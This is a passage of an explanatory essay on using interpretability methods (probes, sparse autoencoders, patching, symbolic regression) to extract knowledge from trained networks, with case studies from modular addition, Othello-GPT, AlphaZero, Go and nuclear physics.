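Once developers are satisfied that a model is safe to study, they can begin the proposal's second step, which is to find out what the model has learned. They choose inputs, run the model on them and record the activations. They split the activations into parts, name the parts, and then change some of them to see whether the output changes as expected from the names. Sharkey and colleagues call this reverse engineering, and they consider it finished when an explanation of the network holds up. Microscope AI also requires testing whether the explanation is true of the proteins, languages or markets that the data describe.

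The choice of inputs limits what researchers can find and can also mislead them about what they have found. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment with BERT, an early Google language model, in which people looked at the texts that most activated a given direction and said what the direction stood for. They interpreted the same direction very differently depending on which collection the texts came from.

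### Probes

A probe answers a question that the researcher already has. Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a language model distinguishes texts about enzymes from other texts. She labels a few thousand texts, runs the model on each, and records the activations of one layer as a list of numbers, h. A linear probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

The list w holds one weight for each number in h, and w · h means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The sigmoid turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 0.5 and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts only w and b, until p is close to 1 for the enzyme texts and close to 0 for the rest. If the probe also classifies new texts correctly, the layer carries information about enzymes, and w is a direction that tracks it.

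A probe can show where in a network a concept becomes available, but someone must first define the concept well enough to label examples. A probe therefore can't reveal a family of enzymes that the model has learned to recognize but no biologist has described.

Sharkey and colleagues also warn that probes detect correlations. If the biologist took her enzyme texts from journals and her other texts from newspapers, her probe may have learned to recognise academic prose. Even a probe trained on well-chosen texts doesn't show that the model uses the information it detects, since a layer can carry information that never influences the output. Sharkey and colleagues recommend treating a successful probe as a hypothesis and testing it by intervention.

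### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns from the activations alone. In its simplest form it has these parts:

- **Encoder:** z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)
- **Decoder:** ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
- **Loss:** ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The encoder turns h into a much longer list, z. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of z can be exactly zero. The decoder rebuilds h by adding up fixed directions (the columns of W_dec), each multiplied by its entry in z. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the entries of z. A larger λ leaves fewer nonzero entries but makes the reconstruction less accurate. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) gives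 the ideal penalty as the number of nonzero entries. In practice, the sum replaces this count because gradient descent can't minimize a count directly.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. They used a dictionary of 73,728 directions for a layer whose activations are lists of 2,304 numbers. The dictionary is this large because networks may store more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. This idea, called the superposition hypothesis, is still disputed.

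The directions come without names. To name one, a person or a language model reads the texts that activate it most and writes a description, such as "terms related to measurements". Korznikov and colleagues then gave the description to a second copy of the language model, along with 50 texts that activated the direction and 50 that didn't, and asked it to tell them apart. The share of correct answers is the interpretability score, and guessing would give about 0.5. (Researchers have also trained models to describe activations in words directly.)

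Of these methods, this one comes closest to what microscope AI needs, because it can find things nobody was looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such discovery is also the main use of autoencoders. They cite a test on 113 classification tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player, where classifiers using autoencoder features did no better than ordinary probes trained on the activations. They suggest this is because the rebuilt activations contain less information than the originals. A probe is therefore the better choice when researchers know what to look for, and an autoencoder when they don't.

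Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it as the answer beforehand, even if the concept itself is familiar. For example, a researcher might discover that surprise predicts which headlines people click on. A concept that people have no word for is harder to find this way, because the naming step relies on descriptions in existing language.

Autoencoders also miss a lot. According to Sharkey and colleagues, when researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with copies rebuilt from a dictionary of 16 million directions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery directly by making artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7–9%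 of them, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. The best design found 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. This is a problem for microscope AI, since people are more likely to know the common patterns already.

### Activation patching

Patching tests whether a part of the network affects the output. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces an internal value with the value from a run on another input, and lets the computation finish:

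effect = y(with hᵢ replaced by hᵢ′) − y(unchanged).

Here hᵢ is the original value, hᵢ′ is the replacement, and y is a measure of the output. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of the inputs "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If y is the score for "Rome" minus the score for "Paris", then copying a value from the Italy run into the France run raises y when that value carries information about the country. Values that mark the answer as a city are the same in both runs, so patching them has no effect, however important they are. Jenner and colleagues used this method on Leela.

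Researchers can find where a behaviour comes from by patching one part of the network after another. They don't learn what each part means this way, and they have to choose which two inputs to compare. Each patch also takes a full run of the network, so for large dictionaries they often estimate the effects from gradients (how fast the output changes with each value), which is faster but less exact.

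A large effect is good evidence that the part matters for that pair of inputs, but a small effect is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because other parts of a network sometimes act as backups. A replacement can also put the network in a state that no real input would produce, and researchers may learn little from its behaviour there.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression fits a formula to a network's behaviour. A program collects pairs of inputs xᵢ and network outputs f(xᵢ), then tries out formulas g built from a chosen set of ingredients, such as addition, multiplication, powers and sines. It looks for the formula that minimises

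Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² + λ · length(g).

The length penalty matters because a long enough formula can fit almost any data. Researchers can apply the method to a whole network or to one internal part of it, and they may discover a relationship that nobody proposed. But the search can only find formulas made from the variables and operations they allowed. It also needs inputs that are meaningful quantities, such as mass or distance, because a formula in terms of the brightness of single pixels would be of little use.

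A good fit shows that the formula agrees with the network on the inputs tested, but the network may compute its answers differently. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call agreement in outputs "behavioural faithfulness" and agreement in the intermediate steps "explanatory faithfulness".

### A network that adds by rotation

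In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out nearly the whole computation of a small network. Its task was modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With 7 hours, numbered 0 to 6, 5 + 4 gives 2, because 9 is 2 more than a full turn. The network's task used p = 113 hours. The network received two numbers, a and b, and scored each possible answer c. It had one layer with 512 neurons and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

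At first the network memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. It became almost perfect on pairs it had never seen only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Inspecting the network early in training would have revealed little more than memorised sums.

The rule it ended up with is easiest to follow on the 7-hour clock, with a = 5 and b = 4:

1. Put each number on a circle, where one hour is an angle of w = 2π/7, or about 51 degrees. The network stores a position as a cosine and a sine, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4.
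2. Add the two angles by multiplying these values together:
   - cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = −0.22
   - sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = 0.97
3. Score each answer c by how close it lies to that position:
   - cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. Pick the answer with the highest score.

For c = 2 the score is cos(2π(5+4−2)/7) = cos(2π) = 1. For c = 3 it is cos(2π · 6/7), or about 0.62, so the rule gives 2.

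With 113 hours, a single circle leaves a tiny margin, because the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles at once. On circle k, each hour moves the hand k times as far, and the network adds up the scores from the different circles. They all give their maximum at the right answer but disagree about the wrong ones. On the 7-hour clock, three circles are enough to give every wrong answer the same low score:

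| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from one circle (k = 1) | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Total from three circles (k = 1, 2, 3) | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Nanda and colleagues found this rule in the weights. They applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves, to the weights that turn the input numbers into activations. Only six of 56 possible frequencies were noticeably present, and the rest of the network used five of them (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights leading from the neurons to the scores reduced to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The formulas in step 2 explained 93–98% of the variation in the activations along these directions.

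The researchers then replaced the activations of 433 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy didn't change. Deleting the ten directions from the neurons' activations made the network do worse than uniform guessing, while keeping only those ten halved its error.

This is about as complete as a readout gets, and the conditions were unusually favorable. The researchers could run every possible input, the data had no noise, and the rule can be proved correct with trigonometry. Even so, they report that the analysis took a lot of manual effort and say that larger models will need automated methods.

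Researchers learned how this network adds, but nothing new about addition itself, and other networks may add differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which changing the training settings produced a different mechanism for the same task. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), however, reports that the trigonometric mechanism also appears in an image generator that adds numbers given as pictures.

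The formula (a + b) mod 113 would match the trained network's answers almost perfectly without showing that the network uses circles to compute them. It would be useless for a safety check, because a hidden search would be part of how a network gets its answers. Someone who wanted to know the rule behind the data, though, would prefer the short formula. Microscope AI can therefore sometimes rely on behavioural faithfulness alone to extract knowledge, but not to check for optimisation.

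### Three standards of evidence

Researchers need separate evidence to show that a feature is readable, that it causes a network's behaviour, and that it reflects something true about the world. Sharkey and colleagues mention that image classifiers sometimes recognise a fish by the fingers of the person holding it. Suppose a researcher finds a feature in such a network that responds to fingers. The feature is readable, since anyone can see what activates it. If deleting it makes the network miss fish, it also causes the behaviour. But the network has learned a fact about photographs of fish, which anglers often take while holding their catch, and not a fact about fish anatomy.

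Readability is the easiest to establish, but on its own it is weak evidence of what a network has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with copies whose trained weights had been replaced by random numbers of the same average size and spread. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on both versions, had a language model describe a sample of 100 features from each autoencoder, and tested how well the descriptions predicted which words activated the features. The random networks had learned nothing, yet in many settings they scored about as well as the trained ones.

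The scores were meaningful, since they fell almost to chance when the researchers fed a trained model a new random vector every time a word appeared, so that no word had a stable representation. A likely explanation for the main result is that text already has a structure autoencoders can pick out, because any one word or topic is rare, and a random network preserves much of this structure. Heap and colleagues support this explanation with toy models but leave the question open.

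They also found a difference that the scores didn't reflect. Features in the random networks tended to respond to one or a few words at every depth, while features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. They claim only that a high average score can't show that autoencoders find more in trained models than in random ones.

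For microscope AI, a readable feature is therefore no evidence that the network discovered anything. A feature for the word "enzyme" may describe the text correctly, but a word count would have found it too. Anyone who claims a discovery should run the same procedure on a copy of the network with random weights and count only what the trained network adds. The amount it adds will vary with the data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier comparisons, one with a one-layer language model and one with chess games, in which trained networks did clearly better than random ones, but those results may not hold for proteins or medical scans.

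Tests of causal effect are harder to pass by accident, but the standard ones are also imperfect. Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged but forced the autoencoder's directions to stay close to their random starting values. They then used this restricted autoencoder to edit facts. For example, swapping some of the entries for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about what language Parisians speak. The restricted autoencoder did as well as a normal one (0.73 against 0.72, where higher is better). Scores dropped to around 0.6 when the directions were completely frozen, so learning them does help.

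In this test, a program learns which of tens of thousands of entries to swap. Success shows that the chosen entries together carry information about the country, but they could do so even if none of them were a unit that the network itself uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current tests rather than of autoencoders. Nanda and colleagues had stronger evidence because they predicted a formula for what each part computes and replaced the part with that formula.

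Researchers have to look outside the network to show that a finding is true of the world. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) criticize interpretability research for often confusing auditing a model with learning about what it models. Their example uses data on pupils in Portuguese schools, who get grades from 0 to 20. A simple linear model predicts that each extra point in Portuguese goes with 0.77 extra points in mathematics. The 0.77 describes a relationship between pupils' grades, and standard statistics gives its margin of error (0.63 to 0.91). A neural network that uses all the data on each pupil predicts far better, cutting the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights describes pupils in this way.

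Freiesleben and colleagues think that reading the separate elements of such a network is hopeless. They prefer to analyse the model as a whole, for instance by calculating the average mathematics grade it predicts for pupils with a given grade in Portuguese. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful, arguing that a network that does well on new data has learned some of the world's structure, so its internal steps contain an explanation that people could extract. They admit that this depends on the conjecture that people can understand what such networks learn.

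The network that adds by rotation shows that the hopeful view is sometimes right. For the pupils, though, querying the whole model is simpler and gives a margin of error, which readouts of features usually lack. Querying works here because the inputs already have names, like "grade in Portuguese". A model trained on raw DNA or microscope images has no such named inputs, so researchers will probably have to look inside it to find out which quantities matter.

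Either way, they first get an association. Freiesleben and colleagues stress that without further assumptions these methods can't reveal causes in the world, even when the model is accurate and the analysis is sound. If pupils who are good at Portuguese are also good at mathematics, more Portuguese lessons may still not improve their mathematics, and a school would have to try the extra lessons to find out.

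## What has been learned from game-playing systems

Board games are a good test of whether people can learn from inspecting a network, because the best programs are far stronger than any person. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero an Elo rating of 5,185. No human has passed 3,900. Under the usual Elo formula, a player rated 1,285 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in 1,600, so a program as strong as AlphaGo Zero has probably learned things about Go that people haven't.

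The rules of a game also fix every legal move and every result, so a researcher doesn't have to wonder whether some unmeasured cause explains a pattern, as they would with the pupils' grades. Players can test a claimed insight in an afternoon, while a claim about a drug might need years of trials. Chess players have recorded their games for centuries, so researchers have a fair idea of what people already know.

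### A board that nobody described

Othello-GPT is a small model that learns only by prediction, as Hubinger's definition requires. Li and colleagues introduced it in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips any unbroken line of the opponent's discs between it and another of the player's discs. A disc can change colour several times, so a list of the moves doesn't directly show who holds which square.

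Li and colleagues trained the network on such lists to predict the next legal move, without giving it any information about the rules or the board. Its vocabulary was 60 symbols, one for each square on which a player can move. The version that later researchers studied learned from games of random legal moves, so it had no strategy to imitate. The network learned to predict legal moves with high accuracy, even though there are far too many possible games to memorise.

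It did so by keeping track of the board. Probes could read the state of each square from the activations, and when the researchers edited the activations to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed to match. At first only probes with an extra layer worked well, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated form. Nanda, who had led the work on modular addition, found a simpler explanation with two co-authors in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The earlier probes had been trained to detect black and white discs. Plain linear probes worked well once they were trained to detect the current player's discs and the opponent's instead. The network predicts moves for both sides in turn, so ownership is more useful to it than colour.

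The first probes used a slightly wrong concept, which made simple knowledge look complicated. Correcting the concept was fairly easy because people understand how Othello works. In a subject that people don't understand, they wouldn't know which concept to try next.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They found that the models learned very similar features of the board, which makes it less likely that the original result was a quirk of one network. Othello-GPT is clear evidence that predictors can learn the structure behind their data, but the only knowledge of Othello it has yielded is the layout of the board, which players already knew.

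### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero has learned more things that people might want to know. Like Leela Chess Zero, it combines a neural network with a search program. The network gives a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations. The network trains only on games that the system plays against itself.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2021) examines whether the network had arrived at human ideas about chess. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, was a co-author. The team defined a concept as any formula that turns a position into a number. Some concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine whose programmers had written in their own ideas of what makes a position good, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces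 can move). The team wrote another 116, such as whether a player has both bishops or could capture the opponent's queen.

They trained a separate linear probe for each concept, at every depth of the network and at many points over a million training steps, using up to 100,000 positions from human games. They also applied the probes to the raw board and to the untrained network, whose weights were random. Heap and colleagues' results show why this comparison is needed. For many concepts, the probes did poorly on both and well on the trained network.

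Many of the concepts appeared at about the same time in training. The probes' accuracy stayed low until around 32,000 training steps and then rose sharply. Within the trained network, accuracy rose over roughly the first ten of the 20 blocks of layers and then levelled off.

The researchers also tested how well human concepts explain AlphaZero's estimate of who is winning. They fitted a formula to that estimate using only the difference in the number of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. After 128,000 training steps, the formula's weights were close to the piece values that beginners learn. A second formula used broader concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Material (the total value of the pieces) and space began to matter by 2,000 steps, while king safety, threats and mobility began to matter only after 8,000 and had little effect before 32,000. Sensible opening moves became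 common between 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

Before he had seen the other results, Kramnik compared games played between versions from different stages of training. He thought the version at 16,000 steps estimated the value of pieces only crudely, while the version at 32,000 steps estimated it well. Later versions, in his view, improved mainly at evaluating attacks on the king. His assessment agrees well with the measurements, although it is one expert's opinion.

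Some of what a network learns depends on chance in its training. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two main replies on the third move (3...Nf6 and 3...a6), which many experts now consider equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts. Two of the networks gave the first reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second between 85% and 90%. Someone who inspected only one network could have concluded that one reply was clearly better. Training several networks and trusting only what they share would guard against this mistake, but it would take several times as much computation.

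Cases where a human concept fits badly can also be informative. A probe for Stockfish's overall score made some extreme errors, and in all 12 that were too favourable to White, Black's queen could be captured during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero's network already accounts for the capture, while Stockfish relies on its search to find it.

Still, the probes covered only the human concepts on the researchers' list. Their accuracy for most of these concepts had levelled off by the middle of the network, so the second half was either choosing a move or computing something that wasn't on the list. The team also tried a method that splits the activations into recurring patterns without needing labels, but most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. AlphaZero also doesn't seem to use everything the probes found. Its early layers contained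 information about the imbalance between different kinds of pieces, a concept taken from Stockfish, but this concept seems to have played almost no part in its estimates.

### Searching for concepts that people lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025; preprint 2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, looked for concepts that guide a plan over several moves, that another player could learn, and that do not appear in human games.

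"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" selected positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version is likely to be using something it learned late there, which is more likely to be unfamiliar to people.

AlphaZero's search provides a favoured line for each position, meaning a sequence of moves and replies, along with lines that it judged worse. If the favoured line carries out a plan, there should be a direction in the network's activations that scores higher along that line than along a worse one. Schut and colleagues searched for a list of weights, v, that solves this problem:

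minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t.

Here zₜ⁺ is the list of activations t steps into the favoured line, and zₜ⁻ is the corresponding list for the worse line. As in a sparse autoencoder, keeping ‖v‖₁ (the sum of the absolute values of v's entries) small pushes most entries to zero. Setting every entry of v to zero would satisfy the condition as written, so a useful solution has to put the favoured line ahead by some margin. The problem is convex, so a program searching for the best solution can't get stuck at a worse one.

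A vector v that passes a single comparison may do so by coincidence. In an invented example with three activations, suppose the activations of the favoured line minus those of a worse line are (0, −2, 1), and the required margin is 1. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute values is v = (0, −0.5, 0), which relies on the second activation. If a second worse line gives a difference of (1, 3, 1), this v scores −1.5 and fails. The smallest solution that passes both comparisons is (0, 0, 1), which relies on the third activation instead. Schut and colleagues therefore compared each favoured line with many worse ones that branched off at different points.

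For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers also left out pairs of lines that the search had rated about equally, since the choice between them could be arbitrary.

The researchers focused on two late layers, partly because of a comparison with human play. In one of them, positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmasters' games. The gap is only about 5%, but it suggested that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack.

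The search produced many candidate concepts, and two filters removed most of them. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. For each concept, the researchers took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained this student to copy the final version's move probabilities on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. They dropped the concept if the student didn't improve, which removed 97.6% of the candidates.

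The second filter was novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions in human games and then from the main directions in AlphaZero's games. They kept the vector only if AlphaZero's directions did better however many directions they used, which removed another 27.1%. The test compares a concept with the games people have played, so an idea that grandmasters understand but think too risky against a human opponent would be absent from the records and pass as new.

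### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, studied the surviving concepts. The researchers made puzzles for each concept by finding positions where its vector separated AlphaZero's favoured line from a worse one. They randomly split the puzzles between a first test and a final test. Each player worked on a different set of three or four concepts, normally with four puzzles per concept in each test.

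The players first solved their puzzles without help. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody described the concepts to them or told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
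| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. The extra move matters a few moves later, when White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. White then stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed, and would be losing if the pawn were still on h7. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first test and two of the four in the last.

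Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and the numbers are small. The player with the largest gain had started from zero and could only improve, while the player with the best first score gained a single puzzle. With four puzzles per concept, a slightly easier set in the final test could produce much of the change. Schut and colleagues report an average gain per concept of 0.85 puzzles with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because the published results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each of the 13 concepts counts as one observation. With a standard error of 0.3, the gain would still pass the usual significance test, but much more narrowly.

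A larger problem is that the study had no control group, such as grandmasters who studied ordinary hard puzzles, or randomly chosen positions from AlphaZero's games, before taking the same final test. The players may have learned only that these puzzles tend to have strange answers, and so looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but a control group would have tested it. The marking makes the worry more serious, because a player who guessed at AlphaZero's style would score as well as one who understood its plans.

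Even if the players learned the concepts, nobody can say exactly what they learned. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to reach longer-term goals, often by improving where the pieces stand. They link it to known concepts such as space, but concede that it isn't clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. A chess player can use a plan without having a name for it, but a doctor who learned to recognise a pattern this way would find it much harder to justify a treatment to anybody else.

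### What inspection added

The grandmasters saw positions and AlphaZero's moves, but none of its activations. Any strong program can supply moves, so if inspecting the network helped them, it helped through the selection of positions they studied.

There is some evidence that this choice matters, but it comes from the student networks. Schut and colleagues trained some students on a concept's positions and others on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Both groups received AlphaZero's preferred moves. The students trained on the concept's positions improved much more. Within 50 rounds of training, they reached a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

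Students trained on the concept's positions also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions. This suggests that the concept's positions were better exercises in general, and their advantage may have had little to do with any particular concept. A simpler way of selecting positions might have worked nearly as well. The researchers' first step was to pick positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagree, which requires only the programs' preferred moves. Comparing students trained on those positions with students trained on the concepts' positions would show more clearly what the activations added.

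Go players have meanwhile learned a great deal from programs without inspecting their internals. Schut and colleagues' main example of knowledge that only a machine had is a move that AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, a former world champion. People discovered the move by watching the game. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human choosing it at 1 in 10,000.

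Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how professional Go play changed after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. They collected more than 5.8 million moves from games played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, they used the superhuman program KataGo to simulate 10,000 game patterns, and compared the win rates after the human's choice and after KataGo's. The quality of human moves had changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, but rose markedly after it and the release of similar programs the following year.

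Players also became more inventive. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence missing from all earlier games in their data. This move had been coming later as the records grew, but after 2016 it came sooner. The new moves also got better. Before the programs arrived, they scored 0.61 points lower on the quality index than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. New moves then improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

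Copying explains part of this improvement. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that people have chosen the same move as a program like AlphaGo Zero much more often since 2017. But Shin and colleagues found a similar improvement among the roughly 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position the players can't have memorised. It rose too in replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's preferred line. The players seem to have learned something general from the programs, much as Schut and colleagues hoped their grandmasters would.

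This evidence also has weaknesses. Shin and colleagues compared players before and after a particular date, so other changes around the same time may have affected the results. Both their study and the grandmaster study judge people by a program's estimates, which favours players whose style resembles the program's.

For games, the evidence that people learn from a program's outputs is much stronger than the evidence that they learn more when someone inspects its activations. Go players could use the programs as tutors for years and ask about any position they liked, while the grandmasters had a few dozen puzzles and a fixed amount of time, so the two studies can't show which method teaches more per hour. Still, strong players can evidently learn a good deal from a program without anyone inspecting its activations.

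The Go players' method requires a program that plays, which is harmless in a board game. If the system were an agent that runs laboratory equipment or trades shares, watching it work would mean accepting the risks that microscope AI is meant to avoid, so a method that reads the network without letting it act would be more useful. The grandmaster study doesn't test such a method, because its lessons consisted of AlphaZero's own moves. Schut and colleagues suggest that future players could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero replies. That would probably teach them more, but it would also make it harder to tell what the activations had contributed.

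## What has been learned from scientific models

A scientific model might predict the energy of an atomic nucleus from its numbers of protons and neutrons, or the next letter in a stretch of DNA. Unlike AlphaZero, it doesn't play a game that people can learn from by watching. Because it is trained only on scientific data, it fits Hubinger's idea of a predictor better than AlphaZero does and learns little about the people who inspect it.

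A model trained on scientific data may contain patterns that no scientist has named. Sharkey and colleagues write that the usual methods of analysis reflect what researchers already expect, typically assume linear relationships, and can't handle huge data sets that mix several kinds of measurement. Neural networks can find complicated patterns in such data.

For these reasons, narrow scientific models are the closest thing to microscope AI in practice. The match is imperfect because developers usually want to use the predictions too, for instance to diagnose patients. The studies below also include no checks for learned optimisation, though few people would worry about that in networks this narrow.

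Most of the results so far are rediscoveries. When researchers recover a known law from a network, they can check it against a textbook, but they also knew what to look for. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work where the laws are not yet known. A discovery needs support from new data or an experiment, and it should be something that simpler methods would have missed.

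### Known physics

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained small networks on up to ten properties of 3,363 atomic nuclei. The most important was binding energy, the energy needed to pull a nucleus apart into its protons and neutrons. Physicists have had a good formula for it since 1935. For Z protons, N neutrons and A = Z + N, it is

E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C (Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z).

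The formula treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Binding energy grows with volume. It is reduced by the surface, where particles have fewer neighbours to bond with, by the repulsion between protons, and by any imbalance between the numbers of protons (Z) and neutrons (N). The last term, pairing, raises the binding energy when Z and N are both even and lowers it when both are odd.

The networks received none of this. They learned a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each possible value of Z and N. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and saw that the embeddings formed a helix with the values in order. Stretching the helix lengthwise changed the predicted energies much as the volume term does. Widening it made the energy fall off more sharply on either side of the best balance of protons and neutrons, an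 effect that probably corresponds to the fourth term. Even and odd values also lay apart, as pairing would suggest, and more clearly so in networks that did better on nuclei they hadn't seen.

Kitouni and colleagues then compared the main directions in the last inner layer with a list of known physical terms. One direction closely matched the volume term and another the pairing term. A third had a staircase pattern that the 1935 formula doesn't predict. It resembled a correction from the nuclear shell model, in which nuclei with certain "magic numbers" of protons or neutrons, such as 20, 28 or 50, are especially stable.

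It is impressive that a network with no physics built in found the shells, but physicists found them more simply. The 1935 formula failed for nuclei with magic numbers, which led them to the shell model. Subtracting the formula's predictions from the measurements is enough to show the pattern. The matching also relied on a list of terms that people had already worked out.

Some of the structure, including the helix, came from the training settings rather than from facts about nuclei. When the researchers removed weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, the embeddings formed a continuous line with no helix, and accuracy on unseen nuclei was roughly comparable.

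Kitouni and colleagues also tried to get something new out of the network. They applied symbolic regression to the directions in its last inner layer and combined two of the results into a formula:

E = a₁(−0.09 + 10⁻⁶Z²)[A + 2.5 sin(0.25 − 0.13N + 0.2Z)] + a₂ · 0.97^N + b,

with a₁ = −88,062.52, a₂ = −171,331.53 and b = 95,815.44, in thousands of electronvolts (keV). Its typical error was about 4,600 keV, against 8,000 keV for the 1935 formula. Symbolic regression on the raw data, with the same number of free parameters, did considerably worse, so the network's internal features did help.

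The new formula is still a poor candidate for a law. The researchers fitted its coefficients to measured binding energies and don't report a separate error for nuclei left out of the fit. The 1935 formula is also easy to beat, since physicists have added several corrections to it. The new formula fails badly for light nuclei. Separating the two protons and two neutrons of helium-4 takes about 28,000 keV, but the formula gives roughly −26,000 keV, which would mean the nucleus flies apart by itself. Kitouni and colleagues concede that their formula is harder to interpret than the old one. They think the network has learned the shell model with corrections that make it more accurate. Those corrections would be a discovery, but in 2024 the researchers were still trying to decode them.

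In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a network on 30 years of data about the movements of the Sun, planets and larger moons, then used symbolic regression to describe the forces it had learned. The result was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The method also inferred the masses, which the researchers had not supplied. But they did build in Newton's second and third laws of motion and the assumption that physics works the same way in every place and direction, which they knew was safe because they already knew the law they were looking for.

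### Labels for proteins and genomes

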